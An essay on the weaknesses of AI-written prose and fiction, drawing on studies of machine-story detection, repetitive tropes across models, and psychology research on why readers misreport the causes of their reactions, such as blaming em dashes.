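> Storing bread isn't just about convenience — it's about preserving quality. Temperature, moisture, and time all play a crucial role, underscoring the importance of proper storage. The refrigerator offers significant benefits; however, it also presents unique challenges. Ultimately, understanding these factors is the key to enjoying bread that is fresh, flavorful, and satisfying.

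Version B removes the markers and leaves the failures:

> The way people store bread affects its quality. Temperature and moisture both matter, so people should store bread properly. The fridge has advantages. However, it also has drawbacks. Understanding these factors therefore helps people to keep their bread fresh.

Version C repairs the failures:

> Bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. As a loaf ages, its starch forms crystals that make the crumb firm, and this happens fastest a few degrees above freezing. The fridge does slow mould, so it suits a loaf that would otherwise go mouldy before you finished it. A freezer slows both staling and mould, so it is the best place for bread you won't eat within a few days.

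B drops A's dash, "isn't just" contrast, "crucial", "underscoring", "ultimately" and lists of three. It is shorter and less irritating, but still useless to the person who asked. Nothing in it could be wrong, and it would be just as true of cheese. Its opening, its advice to store bread properly and its conclusion could all be summarized in the margin as "storage matters". The last sentence uses "therefore" to draw a conclusion from advantages and drawbacks that the paragraph never names, and its subject is "understanding", although the question was about the fridge.

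C answers the question in its first sentence, and anyone can check the answer by wrapping two halves of a loaf in the same way, putting one in the fridge and comparing them after a couple of days. It replaces the vague drawback with staling, which it explains, and the vague advantage with slower mould. It gives the most space to staling because people are least likely to know about it. "So" appears twice, and changing either to "however" would make the sentence nonsensical. If cheese replaced bread, the explanation would fail because cheese has no starch to crystallise. The explanation would work better for cake, which does contain starch, but that isn't a flaw in the paragraph.

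The repair also made the paragraph longer, from 39 words in B to 72 in C. An editor who followed the usual advice for padded prose and cut B would end up with something like "Storage affects freshness." The facts about starch and mould aren't in B, so whoever writes C has to know them already or look them up.

### Is the thought missing?

Mills would say that B is missing a thought. People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess until they sort out the idea, so readers could treat clear prose as evidence of clear thinking. That evidence is unreliable when a model does the writing, because it will put a vague idea into clear sentences. Mills adds that if a writer asks Claude to find holes in a muddled argument, Claude makes up more or less random objections, which the writer then hedges against. The finished piece has citations and caveats but no considered thought.

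Eve Fairbanks goes further in a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money. She finds AI writing almost impossible to edit because the tone, word choices, structure and facts are all equally bad, leaving nowhere to begin. She also pressed ChatGPT on why it had described market delusions as wearing a "little" hat. It defended the word at length, with a digression about raccoons, and never suggested that the word might be a bad choice. The blog's writer doubts that this proves much, since she had asked a program for a plausible reply about its own text and received one. That seems fair, because a silly defence of a phrase is poor evidence of how the phrase came about.

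A better objection to the argument is that these faults are much older than chatbots. In a comment, a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge traces some of them to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language". Another objection is that sometimes writers have a thought but can't easily express it. One commenter on Mills's essay, a scientist and non-native speaker of English, says language models have hugely improved the lives of colleagues who would otherwise have to beg native speakers for help. Another commenter lets Claude write technical specifications, because only the decisions in them matter.

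Another commenter accuses Mills of confirmation bias, arguing that someone who recognises machine prose only when it is bad will keep believing it is always bad. The commenter compares this to people who were sure they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music, but had noticed only the poor MP3s. Mills accepts that skilled users may escape notice, but still sees a lot of bad machine writing from people who don't realise there is a problem.

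*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), an essay written with Claude, replies to Mills. It opens with the claim that Mills isn't wrong about the failure modes but is "looking at the wrong ones". A charitable reader can reconcile the two halves, perhaps by supposing that Mills describes real failures and overlooks more important ones, but an editor would have asked for clarification.

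The dispute is easier to settle for a particular paragraph than in general, because the two diagnoses call for different repairs. A writer can fix faulty expression by cutting, reordering and choosing better subjects, but a missing thought requires a new fact or a decision. Misplaced emphasis and false connectives are often faults of expression, at least when the writer knows the material. Claims that fit any subject, or that nothing could refute, usually require the writer to think again about the subject itself. Mills is right about a writer who has nothing to add to version B, but too pessimistic about one who knows how bread goes stale. Records of what professional editors change in machine text can help show which case is more common.

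Even a writer who has an idea can lose it by letting a model word it. As Massaro notes, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models asked to edit an essay changed its argument as well as its style, while people revising their own work made much smaller changes.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert spent about two years on a textbook about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's choices, and used language models throughout. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, he reports that they can get a sentence right, but that a whole chapter comes out "muddled in its organization", with confusing wording and random conceptual errors. GPT 5.5 Pro found small typos across a near-final manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, while Claude was a more useful editor and made better suggestions when he was stuck. He kept some sentences that a model wrote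 because he loved them, but they make up well under 1% of the book. He estimates that models save 10% to 20% of the effort.

Lambert thinks this happens because models can write or check one unit, such as a sentence or an equation, but are poor at going back over the units and fitting them together as the text grows, so small errors compound. Models had the same trouble with mathematics and code, he says, until developers began training them on problems whose answers a computer can verify. It is hard to see how a computer could verify the order of a chapter.

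He also took the weakness as a sign that models would struggle with broad scientific problems. He admitted that this was a somewhat controversial view to publish on the day Anthropic announced that Claude had made some progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Organising a chapter and working on a mathematical problem may be different skills.

Lambert's experience supports Mills on one point. He found that working out the early organisation of the book created new knowledge, and he doesn't think models are close to replacing that part of the work. Someone who asks for a finished outline skips that work. But he also blames most people's habit of asking the tools once and accepting the answer. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how it had written a poem, it described making a minimal plan and then writing straight through without redrafting. He expects better long-form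 prose from models that work on a draft at length and consult other models before returning it, though he doubts the improvement would be dramatic.

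## Fiction: tidy plots and devices repeated without purpose

Organisation matters at least as much in fiction as in a textbook. Suppose a model writes about a clockmaker who hasn't spoken to his daughter for ten years. He finds her childhood watch in a drawer, repairs it and decides to post it to her, and the narrator remarks that letting go is also a kind of repair. An editor can easily cut that remark. But the clockmaker still has one problem, which he solves with one decision, and nobody else in the story wants anything that gets in his way. Rewording every line wouldn't fix this, because the plot would have to change, for example by making the daughter not want the watch.

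### Sorting stories by plot

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could tell human stories from machine ones by plot, character and structure alone. The researchers started with 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that would lead to a similar one. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a story from each prompt, apart from a few refusals. This produced a collection of 61,608 human and machine stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

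The researchers then needed a list of questions to ask about every story. They set aside 100 prompts, with six stories each, and had GPT-5.1 reduce each story to a template, a form with fields such as the characters' motives, the causes of events and when the reader learns each fact. GPT-5.1 then compared the templates for each prompt and proposed questions that would bring out the differences, such as how often the story jumps in time. The templates removed most of the original wording, which affected the questions GPT-5.1 proposed. In an early trial on the full stories, it had mostly proposed questions about style.

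After merging near-duplicates, the team had 304 questions, or features, each with a fixed set of answers. They used Gemini 3 Flash to answer every question for each story, based on its full text. They then fed the answers into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. For the main test, they left out 47 features that depended on style, which left 257 about the narrative, and tried the classifier on stories from nearly 1,400 prompts it hadn't seen.

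They scored it with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy would have been misleading. Five in six stories were by machines, so a program that labelled everything "machine" would be right 83% of the time without having learned anything. F1 is calculated separately for each class:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

For the human class, TP is the number of human stories that the program labels correctly, FP is the number of machine stories it labels "human", and FN is the number of human stories it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. With 100 human and 500 machine stories, the program that always answers "machine" gets an F1 score of 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 0.91, for the machine class and 0 for the human class, so its macro-F1 is about 45%.

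The classifier scored 93.2% with the narrative features alone, 85.8% with only the 39 style features, and 96.0% with all 304 features.

The researchers also tested whether editing the style would make the machine stories harder to detect. They had Gemini remove seven kinds of fault, including clichés and purple prose, from 278 of its own stories. The narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A small drop is to be expected if the features describe plot, because edits to style don't change the plot.

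The table gives some of the largest differences that held for all five models.

| What happens in the story | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is an inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations and metaphors | 38% | 81% |
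| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The story explicitly names other works or authors | 47% | 24% |

My clockmaker would be a typical machine protagonist on most of these rows.

 The stories also differed in how far they stood apart from one another. To measure this, Russell and colleagues treated a story's narrative answers as coordinates and calculated its average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. A story with distant neighbours counts as rare. On a scale where 1 is the rarest, human stories averaged 0.71 and machine stories 0.49. The two groups overlap a good deal. If you picked one story of each kind at random, the human one would be rarer about 73% of the time, and the rarest 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by machines. (There were five times as many machine stories to begin with.)

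### Different or worse?

404 Media reported these results in *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, but they can't support that headline. The classifier learned to predict who wrote a story, and its scores don't measure whether anyone enjoyed it. The team's stated goal also concerned origin. Jenna Russell told the site that they hoped to separate human ideas from AI-generated ones.

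The differences in the table are not necessarily faults. More than half of the human stories had a narrator who commented on the theme, and more than half had no subplots. These stories had been published, many in well-known anthologies, so editors presumably thought them good. Rarity is not a reliable measure of quality either, since a story with its pages in the wrong order would be very rare but not good.

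Whether a feature is a fault also depends on the kind of story. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CraftAlign* that an explicit theme and a complete ending may suit a children's fable but feel formulaic in psychological suspense. They also came closer to testing what readers notice. Their program looked for up to five changes to a story's features that would make it look most human to a classifier, and turned these into written instructions that Gemini used to rewrite the whole story. Eight reviewers read 20 sets of five versions and picked the two in each set that seemed most naturally human.

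The reviewers picked the human story 73.8% of the time, the guided rewrite 45.6%, a rewrite without specific instructions 30.6% and the original machine story 24.4%. Rewrites with the same number of randomly chosen changes did about as badly as the originals. So readers seem to respond to some of these features, or at least to what Gemini does when asked to change them. But the reviewers, too, were judging who wrote the stories, not how good they were.

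A second problem is that language models assigned the features. Russell and colleagues checked Gemini's answers against those of two people on 12 stories and found good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, found much less agreement when he compared his own answers with Gemini's for 14 features in 200 of the machine stories. They matched exactly in 85.5% of stories on whether the narrator says "I" or "she", but in only 34.5% on how fully the ending closes the plot, 29% on how explicit the causes of events are, and 28.5% on how far the protagonist takes the initiative.

 

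The features with poor agreement are closely related to the ones behind the claim that machine plots are tidy. The choice of labels also affected how similar the stories appeared. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were about 38% closer together than stories from similar prompts on Gemini's labels, but about 19% closer on Sedaghat Payam's. His labels aren't obviously the right ones, since they are one person's revisions of an AI's draft, and exact agreement is a strict standard for a five-point scale. But a figure such as "69% of machine plots turn on the protagonist's choice" is probably less reliable than the classifier's score, because a classifier can work with any labels that differ consistently between human and machine stories, even if they don't mean quite what their names suggest.

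The prompts may also have created some of the differences. The human authors wrote whatever they wanted, without seeing a prompt. Gemini then condensed each story into a one-paragraph prompt, which left little room for a subplot. Its instructions were to convey the story's "essence / theme / style", so the prompts often included the theme. One prompt describes a bioarchaeologist whose forensic work ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that spells this out at the end is arguably following the prompt. A fairer test would give people and models the same prompts.

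A program can recognise these stories without the plot. Three classifiers that worked directly on the text all scored at least 99.7%. One of them, ModernBERT, scored 99.9% from at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly the first page, and hardly anything has happened in a 5,000-word story by then. The 85.8% for style features therefore reflects how little of a style 39 multiple-choice answers capture, and wording remains the stronger evidence of authorship.

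Wording may also have influenced the narrative labels, because Gemini read the full prose when assigning them. A solemn sentence rhythm, for example, might have led it to give a higher score for moral weight. The editing test is some evidence against this, but Gemini wrote, edited and labelled those stories, and may have left much of its own style intact. Running the text classifiers on the edited versions would show how much of that style remained.

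The difference between the two sets of stories is still real and fairly large, and some of it is in how they are built. Russell and colleagues expect this structural difference to outlast differences in wording, because developers can stop a model from using em dashes much more easily than they can change how it plots a story. That seems likely, given how quickly the em dash went, but confirming it will take several generations of models.

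### Eyeball kicks

Some of the devices that readers tire of in machine fiction are only a phrase long. In a 2025 essay called *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist analysed stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found them full of "eyeball kicks". The term comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg, and nostalgebraist used it for a flashy phrase that catches the reader's attention at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026), by Scott Alexander, collects examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model. In one, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". In another, the narrator introduces absence and latency "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens".

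Both phrases join something abstract or bodiless, such as laughter or absence, to something a person could touch. Emily Dickinson used this device well in "'Hope' is the thing with feathers". The rest of her poem describes the bird, which sings through storms and never asks for a crumb, and each detail adds something about hope. The laughter in the jar, by contrast, becomes amber, then is "ripe with fireflies and porch wine", and finally ferments in the cracks of the floor. These images don't build on one another, and by the end it is hard to say what has happened to the laughter or what the reader has learned about the summer it came from.

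An eyeball kick is harder to count than a dash, because detecting one requires recognizing that laughter can't literally be kept in a jar. The usual repair of replacing one image with another, such as amber with honey, doesn't fix the problem. It helps to ask whether anything later in the story would have to change if the image were removed. Removing the image from Dickinson's poem would mean changing nearly everything that follows.

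A single eyeball kick can still be effective, and Alexander defends some of R1's. He thinks a line about "emotions dyed and draped over sentences" basically makes sense, and grates only when something similar appears every three sentences. Coagulopath, another writer he quotes, complains that R1 seems to pick at random from 20 or 30 stock images, such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats. Coagulopath could recognise the style after about ten samples, and found asking for another version of a story almost pointless because the same things came back.

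### Cheap tricks and refined taste

Alexander turns this into a general theory of taste. He argues that bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first, but that people with long experience of the form get sick of. Good taste means avoiding the loudest tricks so that the audience can notice subtler patterns, which are harder to get right.

Much of his evidence comes from living with toddlers. Their favourite pictures have rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals, and his daughter's favourite song is a relentlessly cheerful one called "Choo Choo Train". All of this works extremely well on toddlers. It also takes little skill, and an artist can always add another smiling animal.

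He thinks models arrive at such tricks because they have little capacity and are under strong pressure to impress. Limited capacity is a doubtful explanation for R1. He calls it a small model, but its 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) made it one of the largest openly available models of its time. It did, however, use only a fraction of them for each word. The pressure to impress is a more plausible explanation, since raters who read quickly may well reward a phrase that sounds literary at first.

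Alexander doubts that refined taste deserves much deference, though. If critics ban the cheap tricks and then the moderately cheap ones, he says, they will be left with art that only ten geniuses can make and only ten connoisseurs can enjoy, and everyone else will live among things they find ugly. He imagines a superintelligence that considers even the best human art a cheap trick and admires only spheres with variations in texture too fine for people to detect. Nobody would give up human art on its advice, so he asks why people should defer to a human expert who makes the same argument. He also doubts that connoisseurs get more pleasure from art, because they seem to spend most of their time criticising it and he can't remember enjoying anything as much as his daughter enjoys "Choo Choo Train".

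These doubts are reasonable, but they excuse machine fiction less than they seem to. Even a reader without refined taste will tire of a trick after using the same chatbot every evening for a month. If Alexander is right, a newcomer who loves the jar of laughter and a regular user who groans at it can both be reporting their reactions accurately, and they differ mainly in how often they have seen the device.

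The theory explains repetition better than it explains emptiness. A reader who stops to picture the mix of amber, fruit and wine will find it muddled even the first time. And if a model replaced eyeball kicks with some other easy effect, its regular readers would be pleased only until they had seen the new one too often.

### Why one story hides the fault

Repetition across stories is invisible to someone who reads only one. Suppose that a device appears in 60% of a model's stories and 5% of human ones, and that a reader starts to see it as a habit after meeting it in three. The chance of meeting it in at least three of ten machine stories is 1 minus the chances of meeting it in none, one or two:

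1 − (0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ + 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 98.8%

For ten human stories, the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.95 gives about 1.2%. The two sources are therefore easy to tell apart after ten stories, but after one story the reader has seen the device at most once, which doesn't look like a habit. Someone who knew both rates could learn something from seeing it once, because the device is 12 times as likely to appear in a machine story. Most readers don't know the rates, which is a reason to show judges several samples.

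Some real devices are about this common. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories with bare requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, which also include "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3%. At that rate of lighthouses, someone who asked for ten stories would have about a 95% chance of getting at least three with one. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

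A person who asked for one story and got one with a lighthouse in it would have no reason to complain. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in contemporary novels, so the models were not simply copying a fashion among novelists. Hamilton and Mimno used small, cheap models to get a large sample, but they report that larger models in the same families behave similarly. They also saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, although a prompt that specifies a genre and subject presumably leaves less room for lighthouses.

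Readers take longer to notice plot habits because human writers have them too. For example, narrators comment on the theme in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones. At those rates, eight or more stories in a set of ten would have such a narrator about 59% of the time if machines wrote them and 7% of the time if people did, so even a reader who kept count could easily miss the difference.

Repeated events are also harder to spot than repeated words. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations had anything similar. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. The wording varied, and any one continuation, read alone, would seem sensible,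 if a little dull.

To measure this, Xu and colleagues cut 100 stories off at successive points, had a model write 20 new continuations from each point, and asked GPT-4 whether each event in the original story came up again. Events from machine stories often did, even when a different model wrote the continuations, while events from human stories rarely did. The scores also correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four readers found each passage, so the repetition is related to how unsurprising a single story feels.

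*Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that the problem persists because the training that makes a model's typical answer more polished also makes its answers more alike, and first-time users see only the polish.

### One author or many?

One objection is that a model may be no more repetitive than a single author with strong habits, and only looks bad because it is compared with many authors. Ten human stories usually come from ten people. Anyone who read ten O. Henry stories in a row would start to expect the surprise endings he was famous for.

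Comparing different models with different people avoids this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post. They used pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have influenced the other, and had ten models write from the same prompts. This also avoids the main problem with StoryScope's prompts, because the human writers were responding to the prompts too. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

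When the first story was by a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. When the first story was by a person, they chose another person's story over a model's only 27% of the time. The second figure rests on 11 comparisons, and the stories were 200 to 300 words long. But an automated version with all ten models gave a similar result. When the first story was by a model, a human story won at most 17% of the comparisons.

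Thennal D K and Hatzel think the leading models have converged on a kind of average story. It resembles many human stories fairly well, which is why a person's story can be closer to a model's than to another person's. On this evidence, a reader tired of one chatbot will get less relief from trying another than a reader tired of O. Henry would get from picking up Chekhov. Telling a model what to avoid or making its word choice more random didn't help much either.

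## Why people cannot report the reasons for their own reactions

A reader who sees a lighthouse in three chatbot stories in one week can easily say what is wrong. It's harder to say why a plot seems flat or an explanation empty, because the cause is spread over the whole text and may be something the writer left out. Psychologists have spent decades asking people why they chose, liked or disliked something. People usually give quick, plausible answers, but in many experiments those answers were wrong.

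### Plausible causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an early experiment in which 152 psychology students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. In the passage, a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some students read the whole passage, and others read a version missing a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. They all rated the passage's emotional impact and then said how each description had affected that impact, or would have if it had been included.

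Neither description made a detectable difference. Average ratings with and without them differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read about it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some students may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

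In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it, many with a worried look at the interviewer.

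Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the process behind a judgement. When people are asked why they reacted as they did, they think of what usually causes such a reaction and pick whatever seems plausible. For example, a guest may say they enjoyed a party because of the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the guest worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that none of their own worst enemies were there.

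If that is right, an outsider who knows only the outline of a situation should give the same explanations as the person who had the reaction. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. Five details varied between copies of the file. For example, some copies included superb grades, and some said the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how each detail had influenced their judgments.

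The women's explanations of their intelligence judgement correlated 0.94 with the details' real effects, where 1 is perfect. For the other three judgements, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so those explanations were not accurate. People who had never seen the file guessed the effects, and their guesses closely matched the women's explanations (0.77 to 0.99) and were about as accurate. The women were probably right about intelligence because it is common knowledge that good grades suggest it. Critics later reanalysed the data and found some evidence that the women did know their own reasons.

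### Defending a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment can show that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify false reasons given by individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

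People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included everything people said in interviews afterwards. They were no more likely to notice when the two women looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews also ruled out that people had seen the swap but been afraid to mention it.

After the pictures were swapped, most people justified a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde might say they chose the woman for her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. A reader's confidence in a reason is therefore poor evidence that it is the real one. A few people did give reasons that fit their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

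The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. These choices were quick and had little at stake, so someone who has spent an hour comparing two essays may well remember their preference better.

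### When explaining changes the judgement

False reasons matter more because giving them can change the judgement itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

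Ratings from the students who had not explained their reactions correlated 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with only 0.11 for those who had. Wilson and Schooler think that the students who explained their reactions focused on features that were easy to put into words, then rated the jams to match. For example, a student who could describe only a jam's chunkiness may have judged it on that.

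The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* offers another explanation. Most of these students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been describing a muddled memory. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more. Five students are far too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that the delay caused some of the disagreement with the experts.

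People can also disagree with a professional taster without being wrong about what they enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by asking students how satisfied they were with their own choices. Each student could take home either a reproduction of an impressionist painting or a humorous poster. Those who first had to explain their preferences were more likely to take a humorous poster, presumably because its appeal is easier to explain. A few weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had not been asked to explain.

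Putting something into words can also interfere with memory, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task.

In *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014), many laboratories repeated the experiment following a plan fixed in advance. Describing the robber immediately after the video lowered people's success rate by only 4 points, but doing so twenty minutes later, just before the line-up, lowered it by 16. So the effect is real, but smaller than in the original experiment and very sensitive to timing. Readers also have an advantage over witnesses because they can usually reread the page.

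Joseph Melcher and Schooler found that this effect depends on experience. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), they tested people who rarely drank red wine, regular drinkers with no training, and trained experts. Everyone tasted a wine and later tried to pick it out from several others. Describing the wine in between made the regular drinkers worse at recognizing it, but not the novices or the experts.

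Melcher and Schooler's explanation is that the regular drinkers could taste differences they had no words for, so their descriptions were a poor substitute for what they had tasted. Novices noticed few fine differences, so they had little to lose by describing what they tasted, and experts had words for the differences they noticed. Many people who read a great deal but have never edited anything are probably in the same position as the regular drinkers, because they have spent decades noticing when prose is good and very little time describing why.

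### What a smooth sentence can hide

The readers and tasters so far knew what they had read or tasted but were wrong about how it affected them. A reader can also react to a fault without noticing it. In *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness* (2013), Laura Batterink and Helen Neville recorded the electrical brain activity of native English speakers as they read sentences. Some sentences had words in the wrong order, such as "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby." A short tone sounded just before or after the error. People had to identify the tone's pitch as fast as they could, then say whether the sentence was grammatical.

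When the tone came first, it distracted people enough that they missed about half of the errors. The missed errors still produced a brain response within a fraction of a second, and people took longer to identify the tone. A later brain response appeared only when people noticed the error.

Two swapped words are a more local fault than the emptiness a reader might sense in a paragraph, and anyone who sees them can say what is wrong. Batterink and Neville also didn't test whether the missed errors made people like the sentences less. Still, their result makes it plausible that readers pick up some problems in a text that they can't report.

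Smooth prose may stop readers from noticing a fault. Psychologists call the ease of taking something in "processing fluency", and people tend to mistake it for a quality of the thing itself. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read.

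Wording can have the same effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, found that people thought "Woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than "Woes unite enemies", although both mean the same thing. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's claim from its poetic qualities. Readers can apparently discount smoothness to some extent if they know to look for it.

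In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Hyunjin Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, but 88% of those who read the question in a clear font missed this, compared with 53% of those who read it in a hard-to-read one. The study was small, and a related finding has not held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled data from more than 7,000 people and found that hard-to-read fonts didn't improve their answers to trick math questions, contrary to what an earlier experiment had suggested.

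Correct grammar, familiar phrases and a connective wherever a reader expects one should make machine prose feel easy to read. A reader could miss a "therefore" that connects nothing for the same reason that people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark often fail to notice that it was Noah's ark. But *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* predicts that people read machine prose more slowly, which suggests that it isn't easy in every respect.

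### How the em dash gets the blame

These findings suggest how a reader might blame the wrong feature of a text, though this is an inference from separate experiments, none of which used AI-written text.

Suppose someone wants to know whether to keep bread in the fridge and reads the first version of the paragraph about bread, which has a dash and mentions benefits and challenges without naming them. The paragraph seems informed because it is easy to read. But the reader finishes it vaguely dissatisfied, still not knowing where to keep the bread.

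Suppose a reader is dissatisfied with a paragraph mainly because it doesn't answer their question, and a friend asks what is wrong with it. Absences like this are hard to report. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to seldom name something that didn't happen as the cause of a judgement, and to name something that did happen instead. So the reader looks for a cause in what is on the page. A dash is easy to see, and the reader needs no technical term except "dash" to complain about it.

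The reader also knows from headlines, jokes and other people's complaints that dashes are supposed to be a sign of AI. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people get many of their theories about causes from the surrounding culture in this way. The reader only has to check the paragraph for a dash, much as the party guest checked for enemies, and once they find one, the explanation seems complete. If the reader then learns that a machine wrote the paragraph, the reasons they give may change again.

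The reader may feel very sure of this explanation even if it is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson think people are most confident when the possible causes are few, noticeable, and plausible, especially if a cultural rule connects them to the result.

Readers may also come to find the dash itself irritating. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed that their dislike of him had made the traits irritating. A reader's dislike of an empty paragraph could spread to its dashes in the same way. The reader would then find the next text with a dash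 annoying, whatever it said.

Readers who blame a dash for a bad paragraph rarely find out that they are wrong. They would have to delete the dash, reread the paragraph and notice that it was no better, and few people have any reason to do that with someone else's writing.

Some people who complain about dashes don't fit this account. Some simply dislike dashes, and others know exactly what is wrong with a paragraph but say "em dash" because it is quicker than explaining. An experiment modelled on the one with the Updike passage could help tell them apart. Half the participants would get the bread paragraph as it stands, and half a version with a full stop in place of the dash. If both groups disliked it equally and the first group blamed the dash, the dash would be a false explanation for most of them.

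A third group could list what they expected to be wrong with a chatbot's advice about bread without reading any. If their list matched the complaints of people who had read the paragraph, the complaints would be weak evidence of that paragraph's faults. This comparison would be worth making wherever someone collects readers' reasons, because it takes little effort and plausible complaints can look very much like observations.

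### When reasons can be trusted

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute that people know so little about their own reasons. They argue that the shoppers in the stocking experiment may have been right to say they chose by quality. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If shoppers preferred each pair to the one before unless it seemed worse, they would choose the last of four identical pairs. They would still be comparing quality, and position would matter only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

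Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people explained their own responses better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's prediction. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the claims he and Nisbett made in 1977 had gone too far.

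In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper, a philosopher makes the different objection that the experiment was a poor test of self-knowledge because it almost encouraged people to make something up. The four pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave was bound to be false.

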